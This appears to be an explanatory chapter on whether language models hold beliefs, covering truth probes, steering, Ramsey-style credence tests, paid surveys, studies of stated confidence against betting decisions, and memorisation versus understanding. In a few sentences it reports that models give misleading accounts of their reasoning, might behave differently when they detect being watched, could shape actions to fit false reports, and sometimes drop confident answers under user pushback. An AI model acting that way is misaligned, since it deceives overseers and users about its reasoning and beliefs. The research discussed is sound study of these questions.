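Even a representation that combines freely with others may not be a belief. A man can imagine in great detail that he is the head chef at a French restaurant, and work out what he would put on the menu. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, use this example to argue that belief has a standard of correctness that other representations lack. If the man believes that he is the head chef, his belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen,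 whereas a daydream is not defective just because it is false.

Hofweber and colleagues apply this to language models, granting for the sake of argument that the models represent the world. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, a state that was part of that picture would be doing what it is supposed to do. Its standard is therefore successful prediction rather than truth, so it is not a belief. Posttraining can change this, because people then reward answers for being truthful, among other things. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model may have no beliefs while a chatbot built from it has some.

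Their argument assumes that a state takes its standard from the process that shaped it, which also causes problems when applied to people. Herrmann and Levinstein remark in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that natural selection shaped us for reproductive success, and that when we track the truth, we do so as a by-product. By natural selection's standard, a false belief that helped our ancestors have children was a success. We still call it defective as a belief, so the standard for beliefs must come at least partly from something other than natural selection.

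The effect of posttraining is also not clear enough to support the argument. Raters can reward only what seems true to them, so the standard the internal states acquire might be seeming true to raters rather than being true. A functionalist can distinguish believing from imagining without appealing to training. The daydreaming man does not set off for the restaurant at five o'clock because his daydream doesn't combine with his desires in the way that x and z combine in the theory of the pan.

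### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers look for belief-like states in a language model with probes, small classifiers like those used to recover the board state from Othello-GPT's activations. A truth probe is trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's activations.

The researchers begin with sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each sentence through the model and record the list of numbers that one chosen layer computes for the last word. They use the last word because only its numbers can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only this list.

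The simplest probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a figure between 0 and 1. If a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant, its output is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)).

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. For a sentence with activations (2, 1), the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p ≈ 0.82. For a sentence with activations (0, 1), the total is −1.5, so p ≈ 0.18. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them until p is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones, leaving the language model unchanged. The finished weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction if the probe works.

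Researchers then test the probe on sentences it was not trained on, preferably about another subject. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that was right about 94% of test statements, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. It also compares probing to decoding a person's thoughts from a brain scan. The smallest unit in such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read every activation in a model they have a copy of.

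### Four requirements

A probe that sorts sentences correctly has not necessarily found a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* sets four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the truth.
2. Coherence: the readings fit together. A sentence and its negation should get opposite readings, and "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same one as "The dog is to the left of the cup".
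3. Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Early probes could be accurate without being coherent. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier that year, using Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, then tested them on scientific facts. The probe on the model's last layer was right 83% of the time. When they negated the test statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 41%, which is below chance. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set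 raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise. They found two truth-related directions in the models' activations. One separates true sentences from false ones in general, and the other depends on whether the sentence is negated. A simple version shows how this could fool a probe. Let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations contain the two numbers t and t × n. A probe with weights g and h then computes

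g × t + h × t × n = t × (g + h × n).

Every training sentence is affirmative, so n = 1 and the two numbers are identical. The probe sorts these sentences correctly whenever g + h is positive, and the training data don't determine which number it relies on. For negated sentences the score is t × (g − h). If h is larger than g, the probe misclassifies every negated sentence.

Another method produced probes that were coherent without being accurate. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to train probes on pairs of opposite sentences without saying which of the two was true. If p₁ is the reading for "The earth is flat" and p₂ the reading for "The earth is not flat", training reduces

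(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)².

The first term pushes the readings to add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite statements should. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so that the probe can't satisfy the first by giving 0.5 for every statement. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, the probes met the training condition almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The probes had mostly learned to detect negation, and at the last layer they gave an average of 0.968 to sentences without "not" and 0.035 to sentences with it.

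Better data can correct such mistakes, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem remains. To train or test a probe for accuracy, researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes. On those sentences, "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists" and very nearly with "found in textbooks". Researchers could expose a probe that detects what is widely believed by adding popular misconceptions to the test, but they can't add sentences on which the scientific consensus is wrong, because they don't know which ones those are. Coherence doesn't help, because the probability that a sentence is both true and widely believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it isn't both.

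Uniformity helps researchers apply a probe to questions whose answers they don't know. A model's representation might be accurate about both cities and numbers but require a different probe for each. The model would still track the truth in some way, but researchers couldn't use the probe for cities to find out what the model takes to be true about medicine.

The criterion of use, which requires a system to act on the information it holds, comes closest to what functionalists mean by a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate it with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, an investor who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own forecasts. In the same way, a probe may extract accurate information that a model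 holds but does not act on.

To test for use, researchers alter the activations, which they call steering, and see whether the model's answers change, as in the Othello experiment. In the example with two activations, subtracting w from (2, 1) gives (0.5, 1.5), and the probe's reading falls from 0.82 to 0.27. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* describes an imaginary case in which someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. After researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, it recommends the newspaper. This would be good evidence of use, because the new answer follows from the supposed falsity of that sentence rather than repeating it.

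Some probes fail this test. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B gave a false answer even though another method could detect the true answer inside the model. Removing the truth probe's direction from the activations never restored the true answer, while removing the direction associated with the false word restored it in 11 cases. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. A probe could read the model's estimate of its audience's expertise, but steering along that direction did not change the model's answers, whereas steering along other directions did.

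### A test of all four in 2026

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four requirements to language models. They trained linear probes on activations from the residual stream and from attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each word, to which every layer adds its results. An attention head is a small part of a layer that moves information from earlier words to later ones.

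In large models, the probes found directions that separated true sentences from false ones well, and steering along these directions reliably changed what the models did afterwards. When Mendozza and Søgaard trained the probes on varied data, the same direction worked across topics. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which, roughly, requires a state to play only the central parts of a belief's causal role.

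Coherence was only moderate. They measured it with calibrated probes, for which about 80% of the sentences that get a reading of 0.8 are true, and by testing probes on datasets they hadn't been trained on. A moderate result is hard to interpret. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Iron conducts heat" and 0.4 to "Iron does not conduct heat", so that the readings add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Either the model has conflicting states or the probe misreads one of them. People aren't perfectly coherent either, and Ellen only partly believes her rule about Spanish nouns. Moderate coherence is compatible with belief, but inferring what a model takes to be true from one reading of one sentence is risky.

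The steering result is stronger evidence of belief than accuracy is, because it shows that the direction affects the model's output. That alone does not show that the direction has the effects a belief would have. If steering only made a model answer "false" instead of "true" when asked about a sentence, the direction might control only the choice of word. To meet the standard set by the umbrella case, steering must also change advice that never mentions the altered sentence.

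### Are internal readings too fragile?

Friedman and Duede argue that this line of research is mistaken from the start, mainly because probes cannot distinguish a belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. They also agree that a probe's success can depend on which concept the researchers decided to look for, and that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" might fit the same labels as "true".

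For example, a climber may treat an old rope as unsafe because a fall would kill her, even though she thinks it would probably hold. She would use it on a practice wall with a thick mat underneath. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same when the stakes change, but acceptances vary with the stakes. Both influence what a person does, fit together reasonably well and occur in many areas of life, so both could meet the four requirements.

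Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin by studying how a system behaves in many situations, varying its instructions, its tools, how much of the conversation it can access and what it was trained on. They borrow a comparison from a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Biologists had to watch birds flap their wings before they could ask what feathers contribute to flight.

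Defenders of probing can accept much of this. The requirement of use already concerns behaviour. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that later research seems to overcome many of the early failures with negation, and that work on a model's internal states may produce important results. The two sides mostly disagree about which evidence should come first.

Herrmann and Levinstein chose internal evidence partly because language models' behaviour was limited when they wrote, consisting mainly of producing text. They also could not measure a model's credences by offering it bets, because a model cannot collect winnings. Chatbots that search the web and run programs now leave a longer record of actions, so limited behaviour is a weaker reason than it was. Herrmann and Levinstein's other reason, that a model's explanation may not match what determined its decision, still holds. For example, a model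 that interviews job applicants may give a respectable explanation for rejecting someone when something else decided the matter. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models' accounts of how they reached their answers are often misleading, and that a system might behave differently when it detects that someone is watching.

It is also hard to tell belief from acceptance by behaviour alone. Suppose a climber tells a chatbot that her rope is ten years old, and it says she can use the rope on the practice wall but not on a cliff. The chatbot may have accepted that the rope is unsafe only when the stakes went up. Or it may have thought throughout that there was a small chance of the rope breaking, and decided that this was too much risk on a cliff. The advice is the same either way. A probe could help if it had already proved reliable about other equipment. Researchers would use it to read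 the model's state for "The rope is unsafe" in both conversations, and again after the climber reports that a laboratory has tested the rope and found it sound. If the reading stayed the same between the wall and the cliff but fell after the laboratory's report, the state would be behaving like a belief.

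## Whether stated answers predict choices

A climber thinks her old rope would probably hold, but she won't hang from it over a cliff. Her refusal depends on how likely she thinks the rope is to break and how much she minds falling. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey looked for a way to separate the two. He doubted that a strong belief is a strong feeling, because people feel hardly anything about what they take for granted. He proposed to measure a belief by how far someone would act on it. The traditional way to do this was to offer the person a bet and find the lowest odds they would accept.

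Ramsey thought this method sound but inexact. A hundred dollars means more to a poor woman than to a rich one, some people dislike gambling, and the offer of a bet can itself change someone's mind. His own example therefore uses a walk instead of money. A man comes to a fork in the road and thinks that the left branch probably leads to his village. Some way off in a field he sees a farmer who would know. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, c the cost of walking over to ask, and p his credence that the left branch is the right one. If he goes left without asking, he can expect p × r + (1 − p) × w. If he asks, he gets r − c. The two are equal when

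p = 1 − c / (r − w).

Suppose the right place is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one. If he would give up at most 2 units to ask, his credence is 0.8, and if he would give up at most 4, it is 0.6.

With bets, the calculation is simpler but harder to interpret. A woman says there is a 60% chance that her train will be late. A friend offers her a bet that pays $2 if it is late and costs her $1 if it isn't. Her expected gain is

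0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80,

so by refusing she gives up 80 cents on average. The bet has a positive expected gain whenever her credence is above 1/3, so her refusal might mean that her real credence is lower than that. But she may dislike gambling, or suspect that her friend has just checked the timetable. If the stakes were $20,000 and $10,000, she might be unable to afford the loss. One refusal can't separate these explanations. If she has also arranged a meeting for five minutes after the train is due, a low credence becomes more plausible.

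### Interpreting a pattern of choices

In the 1950s Donald Davidson tried Ramsey's approach in the laboratory with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. The method needs an event that people consider exactly as likely as not and don't care about for its own sake. Since someone may prefer heads or tails, the researchers used dice with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three.

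The underlying problem, which Davidson later made central to his philosophy, is that a choice depends on both what a person believes and what she wants, so an observer has to work out the two together. He argued that this is possible only if the observer assumes the person is largely rational and mostly right about her surroundings. The observer then looks for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything she says and does.

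Daniel Dennett's version, in "True Believers" (1981), relies more on prediction. He recommends taking the "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. A system whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably and across a wide range, is a believer in the full sense. What someone merely professes may be what Dennett calls an opinion rather than a belief.

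Smolin and Wilder quote a formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whose *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) applies interpretationism to chatbots. On their account, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Experiments can therefore test what a chatbot believes, though how accurate the predictions must be remains open.

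On this view, we should ask how the physics student would bet. He would rely on the phrase when betting on which answer will earn a mark, but not when betting on the next thermometer reading. Interpretationism therefore gives the same result as the anticipation test, that he has a belief about the marking but none about the plate. The blind woman would bet heavily that a sighted stranger will call a ripe banana yellow, and she asks for yellow bananas when she wants to eat them that day.

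If the look-up machine's builders stored a sensible reply to every possible offer, we could use the intentional stance to predict its choices as well as we predict a person's. An interpretationist must then either accept that the machine has beliefs or require believers to arrive at their choices in a certain way.

### Paying people for correct answers

Researchers who survey American voters face the same difficulty as the woman's friend. Republicans have been more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In fact both fell. People who give these answers may believe them, or they may just be expressing support for their party.

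In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested whether partisans believe the answers they give to factual questions. They offered a random part of the sample a reward for correct answers. In the first experiment, part of a national survey, each correct answer improved a person's chance of winning a gift certificate, and the gap between the parties' answers shrank by more than half. In the second, conducted online, small cash payments for correct answers reduced the gap by about 60%. Also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" reduced it by about 80%.

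Paying for "don't know" changes the incentives for people who have no idea which answer is correct. Suppose a correct answer pays $1, and a Democrat gives each of two answers a credence of 0.5. Both answers have an expected payment of 50 cents, so she can choose the one that flatters her party without losing money. If "don't know" pays 60 cents, choosing the flattering answer instead loses her an expected 10 cents. The further fall in the gap therefore suggests that many partisan answers come from people with no firm belief on the subject.

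In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported a similar result for questions about economic conditions such as unemployment. Offering a dollar or two for each correct answer cut the partisan gap roughly in half. A written appeal for accuracy, without payment, also reduced it.

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks (2018) found evidence of partisan cheering without paying people for correct answers. They showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which contained more people. The answer was obvious, but 15% of Trump voters chose the emptier picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Other studies suggest that cheering explains less of the partisan difference in answers. Adam Berinsky (2018) found little sign that people who endorsed political rumours, such as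 that Obama is a Muslim, were insincere. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that substantial partisan gaps remained when they paid for correct answers, and that partisans who could look up information still preferred sources sympathetic to their side.

A paid answer does not necessarily reveal an existing belief either. Money may make people think harder and form a belief they did not have when they first answered. It may also lead them to guess what the researchers consider correct. A man who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures may give the official figure for a dollar and still disbelieve it. Like the physics student, he says what the person with the answer key will reward. A bet on something both sides can see for themselves, such as who takes office in January, avoids the guessing problem, but few disputed facts can be settled this way.

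### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder used three tasks to look for a single credence behind a language model's answers. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, based on a profile with details such as age, weight and history of diabetes. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to discover by discussion who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it judged which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

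There were 500 cases of each kind. For every case, the researchers asked each of nine models for 16 outputs. Three concerned probability: a number from 0 to 1, a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five numerical ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented a decision in three ways, each with four values of a number r:

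- A threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 1/(r + 1).
- A bet: gain r points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 point otherwise.
- A comparison of errors: failing to screen a sick patient costs r times as much as screening a healthy one.

These are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average result. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth accepting when p × r exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above 1/(r + 1). The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. With r = 2, the bet has the same odds as the one about the late train.

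The researchers then assumed that behind all 16 outputs lay one number z between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the model's credence. For each yes-or-no question j, their equation was

logit P(yes | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z),

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The number βⱼ, which must be positive, says how sharply the answer depends on the credence. Together with αⱼ it fixes the credence at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Suppose β = 2 and α = 1.386, which puts this point at 1/3. A credence of 0.6 then gives a 90% chance of accepting the bet, and a credence of 0.2 gives a 20% chance. With a larger β, the model would behave more like someone who always accepts above 1/3 and always refuses below it.

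Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from some of the cases and tested the equation on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by how often the equation ranked pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would be right half the time. For highly capable models, the score was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and results broadly improved with general ability. Neither a second hidden number nor more complicated curves noticeably improved the predictions.

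A further test was whether the equation would work on a kind of decision it had not been fitted to. The researchers replaced the separate αs and βs with a single pair and put in the threshold τ that each instruction implied:

logit P(yes | z) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)].

They fitted this to two of the three framings and predicted the third, then did the same with the subjects, then changed both at once. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models, with ranking scores close to 1, but got considerably worse for weaker ones. A weak model's earlier bets may predict its later ones, but its answers when given a threshold predict them much less well.

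The strongest models also summarised their own credences well. The single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers combined. This performance alone doesn't show that the reports are on the right scale, because the method defines z so that a model's reports average out to it. A model that always reported half the probability it acted on would still be predictable, but if told to act above a probability of 1/3, it would start acting when its reported probability reached only 1/6. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, stayed close to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models departed further from them and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently.

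### Studies that found mismatches

Earlier in 2026, Yamin, Tang and colleagues, including Wilder, presented a stricter test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. It compares both a model's reported probabilities and its decisions with the truth. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses it in only forty of them. If those forty have it more often than the other sixty, the model's decisions contain information missing from its reported probabilities.

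Yamin and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5, plus DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. Every combination of model and task failed, but knowing the decision as well as the report reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of only about 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama. They also checked whether a higher reported probability consistently moved decisions towards the actions that suit a sick patient. The results were compatible with this in 15 of the 16 combinations.

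Together, the two tests use everything an outsider can learn from reports, decisions and outcomes without knowing the model's preferences. Passing them still would not prove that a report is sincere, because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could choose its actions to fit its false reports.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much larger mismatches in seven models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model how confident it was that a future event would happen. In a separate request, they showed it the odds on a forecasting site and told it to bet up to $100 in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its confidence favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin at unfair odds, so the task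 wasn't simply too hard for them.

Part of this mismatch may be reasonable, because the odds the model saw when it bet were themselves evidence about the event. If a model gives an event 70% and then learns that experienced forecasters give it 90%, it may reasonably raise its own estimate, and we can no longer infer from the earlier 70% how it should bet. It is also easy to confuse the likelier side with the better bet. At a credence of 70%, a ticket that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen is worth 30 cents. If it sells for 10 cents, it is a good buy, even though the event will probably happen.

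This explanation doesn't cover the other experiments by Pal and colleagues. In one, they gave models trivia questions and a search tool to use when unsure. A consistent model would search more often when it was less confident, but for most models this relationship was only moderate, and for some it was close to zero. In another, when a user said their answer was wrong, models sometimes gave up answers they were confident of and defended ones they doubted. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure. The models' stated confidence was informative about their accuracy, but they mostly kept answering even when a heavy penalty for wrong answers made it better to abstain. By contrast, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a pilot study with a fictional currency, found that models bet more when they were more likely to be right. They were right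 about 99% of the time when they bet 40,000 coins or more, and about 74% of the time when they bet fewer than 1,000.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how models change their probabilities when they receive evidence. Some ways of giving models evidence produced updates close to Bayes' theorem, while others produced what looked like a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task. This can happen if the model's assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a doctor starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a patient is ill, and two tests each multiply the odds by 9. If she treats the tests as independent, she ends with odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the second test only repeats the first, the right answer is 50%, and a colleague who ignores the second result gets this right. So a departure from Bayes' theorem may be a sensible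 correction, though it still makes the model's credences harder to describe as one consistent set.

### Why the results differ

Differences in model strength explain some of the disagreement. Pal and colleagues tested no model as recent as GPT-5.6, and Smolin and Wilder also found poor coherence in weak models. But among the seven models Pal and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller ones, so general ability can't explain all of it.

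The studies also define consistency differently. A model might report 60% but refuse a bet that wins 2 or loses 1, because it accepts such bets only when it reports at least 70%. Pal and colleagues would count the refusal as inconsistent with the model's confidence. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis would count the model as coherent, even though it doesn't follow the instructions, because the equation can predict its decisions perfectly by placing the threshold at 0.7 instead of the break-even 1/3.

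The results also depend on the task. Smolin and Wilder gave the model the same facts about a patient every time and told it to reason before answering. Pal and colleagues added something new between the report and the action, such as market odds or a user's objection. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models' probabilities were mostly coherent within one conversation but often violated basic rules of probability across separate ones. Without reasoning, models also failed to update accurately on evidence.

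A model's stated probabilities can guide its choices about a patient even when those probabilities are inconsistent with one another. If half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives smokers a 40% chance of heart disease and non-smokers 20%, it should give a patient from this group whose habits it doesn't know a 30% chance. Yamin and colleagues found that models often broke this kind of rule, and that the models that did well on decisions in the same study did not reliably follow it better. Researchers would have to test the same models on all these tasks to find out how much of the remaining disagreement is due to the models.

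### Which entity holds the belief?

When a user tells a chatbot that her cat is called Miso, it would be odd to say the trained model believes this, since the same weights produce replies to thousands of other people who have never mentioned a cat. The computer running the model is also a poor candidate for the believer, because it may serve many conversations at once and a company can move a conversation from one computer to another. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers favours an entity tied to the conversation.

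Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend three candidates. One is the "virtual instance", roughly the model's running computation in a single conversation. They argue that attention connects its states over time somewhat as psychological links connect a person's states. The other two are personas, either within one conversation or across all the conversations in which a model takes on the same persona.

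Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a sea captain who thinks the Earth is flat. The captain refuses, at any odds, to bet that a ship sailing west will come home from the east. In another conversation, the same model plans a flight around the world. We could say that one believer is pretending, or that there are two believers. An interpretationist would want to know how far the captain's belief extends. If the user stops the role-play and asks for real help with a westward voyage from Spain to Japan, and the chatbot gives a route across the Atlantic and the Pacific, then the belief in a flat Earth was only part of a performance.

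Smolin and Wilder compared the trained model with the single conversation in an experiment on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases of each kind and had the model reason about each one five separate times, without asking for a number. They then copied each piece of reasoning into five new conversations and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model was given. For the same patient's profile, the model might answer around 20% after one piece of reasoning and around 40% after another.

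In a second version, the researchers collected all 16 outputs after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, so conversations with the same model had something in common. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same reasoning. Whether the model or the conversation is the right unit therefore depends on the purpose. A doctor can find out what a chatbot usually thinks of such patients by asking it several times, but can better predict its next recommendation by reading what it has just written. The experiment did not vary the persona, so it did not test Beckmann and Butlin's other two candidates.

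### What prediction leaves open

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. A risk calculator shows why. It adds up points for a patient's age, blood pressure and diabetes, converts the total into a probability, and compares this with a threshold the doctor enters. That probability predicts the calculator's output at any threshold, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

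Interpretationists can answer that the calculator's behaviour is too limited. The strongest language models differ from it because they made predictable decisions about kidneys, werewolves and experiments, including decisions of a type that the equation had not been fitted to. But the tests covered little of what a belief normally affects. A doctor who thinks a patient has kidney disease will also order another blood test, be surprised if the result is normal, and hesitate to prescribe ibuprofen. Researchers could test whether the same z predicts responses like these.

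Some of the resistance is to the word "belief" itself. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical post by Jessica on a statistics blog, imagines a speaker who replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions" and finally with "pseudo-probability vectors" as the audience objects to each term. The speaker's best reply is that people's reported beliefs also depend on how they are asked and do not always explain their decisions. The paid surveys support this, though they don't show that people's and language models' answers vary for the same reasons.

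Desire is a harder problem, because Davidson's observer has to discover what a person wants, whereas Smolin and Wilder told the model what to aim for. The points in their bets were worth nothing to the model, and its choice to screen a patient consisted only of answering "A". Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They found language models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's results show more stability than earlier studies did, but only in single decisions with a goal the model was given. The results do not show whether a chatbot would keep to a goal of its own through a long series of actions, or change its plans when it learned that one of its beliefs was false.

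## Telling understanding from memorised answers

A child who has memorised her times tables up to 12 can answer 7 × 8 as quickly as a mathematician. To find out whether she can multiply, her teacher asks for 7 × 14. The tables don't include that answer, so she needs a procedure, such as adding 7 × 10 and 7 × 4 to get 98.

Memorised reproduction means giving an answer because one has stored it, or something very close to it, without having a procedure that would handle new cases. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation in language models similarly, as near-exact retrieval of text the model has seen before, which typically works only if the wording changes very little. Someone who relies on memorisation should fail on questions outside the stored cases, while someone who understands should still be right when the question is reworded or reversed, or when she has to apply what she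 knows.

Memorising is not a fault in itself. Nobody can work out from first principles that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809, so everyone who knows it has memorised it. But unlike someone who has memorised only the words, a person who understands the sentence can also say that Lincoln was six when Napoleon lost at Waterloo in 1815.

These are tests of understanding, not belief. An astronomer could pass all of them on the claim that the sun circles the earth, because she can work out what someone who accepted it would expect. Her own expectations show what she believes. A speaker who fails such a test may still believe something, as Lisa did about her teacher's many suns, but probably less than the words express.

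### Students who could define polarised light

The American physicist Richard Feynman taught in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s and described his students in *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"* (1985). He asked them how to use a single strip of polaroid, which lets through only light that vibrates in one direction, to find that direction. Nobody could answer, even after he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside.

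He then asked about Brewster's angle. The students replied at once that light reflected at this angle from a medium with an index of refraction is completely polarised, meaning that it all vibrates in one direction. They also knew which direction that was, and that the angle θ depends on the index n by the formula

tan θ = n.

For water, n is about 1.33, so θ is about 53 degrees from the vertical. Someone who looks at calm water about 37 degrees below the horizon therefore sees glare that vibrates horizontally. If she turns the polaroid strip until the glare is darkest, she knows that the strip lets through vertical vibrations. The students had recited everything they needed to work this out, but they were surprised to discover that the light was polarised, and they did so only when Feynman told them to look at the bay through the strip and turn it. He concluded that they had memorised everything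 without knowing what it meant, since "a medium with an index" did not make them think of water.

The student who guesses "heat conduction" has one phrase, whereas these students had a connected set of true sentences and a formula. They may have lacked only the belief that water is such a medium. Feynman thought the problem went much deeper, but he was recalling one class some thirty years later, and physics teachers have since collected better evidence.

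In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the *Force Concept Inventory*, a test of 29 multiple-choice questions about force and motion that require no calculation. The wrong options are common student mistakes. In one question, a large truck hits a small car head-on, and students must say which, if either, exerts the greater force on the other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, but many students who can recite the law choose the truck.

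Ordinary teaching changes these answers less than one might hope. In 1998 Richard Hake compared results from 62 courses with 6,542 students, most of whom had taken this test or a forerunner of it. He measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before).

In the 14 traditionally taught courses, the average gain was 0.23. In 48 courses where students regularly worked on problems in class and got immediate feedback, it was 0.48. A class that starts at 45% would end at about 58% with the lower gain and 71% with the higher.

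A student who chooses the truck usually believes something about collisions that contradicts the law she can recite. When the physicist Eric Mazur gave the test at Harvard, one student asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how they really thought about such things. Anyone who can ask this has some understanding of the Newtonian answers but doubts that she believes them.

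Mazur then set two kinds of question about electric circuits in one 1991 examination, and reported the results in *Peer Instruction* (1997). The conceptual question showed three identical bulbs connected in series to a battery, with a switch that lets the current bypass the third bulb. Students had only to say what would increase, decrease or stay the same when the switch was closed. The current rises from V/3R to V/2R, where V is the battery's voltage and R is the resistance of each bulb, so the third bulb goes out and the other two get brighter. The conventional question asked students to calculate a current and a voltage in a more complicated circuit.

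Physicists find the bulb question far easier, but students averaged 4.9 points out of 10 on it and 6.9 on the calculation. About 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs than on the calculation, and some of them scored full marks on the calculation and two points or fewer on the bulbs. These students had learned a procedure that worked for one type of question but taught them little about what happens in a wire. They had not memorised the answer to the calculation, because the numbers were new.

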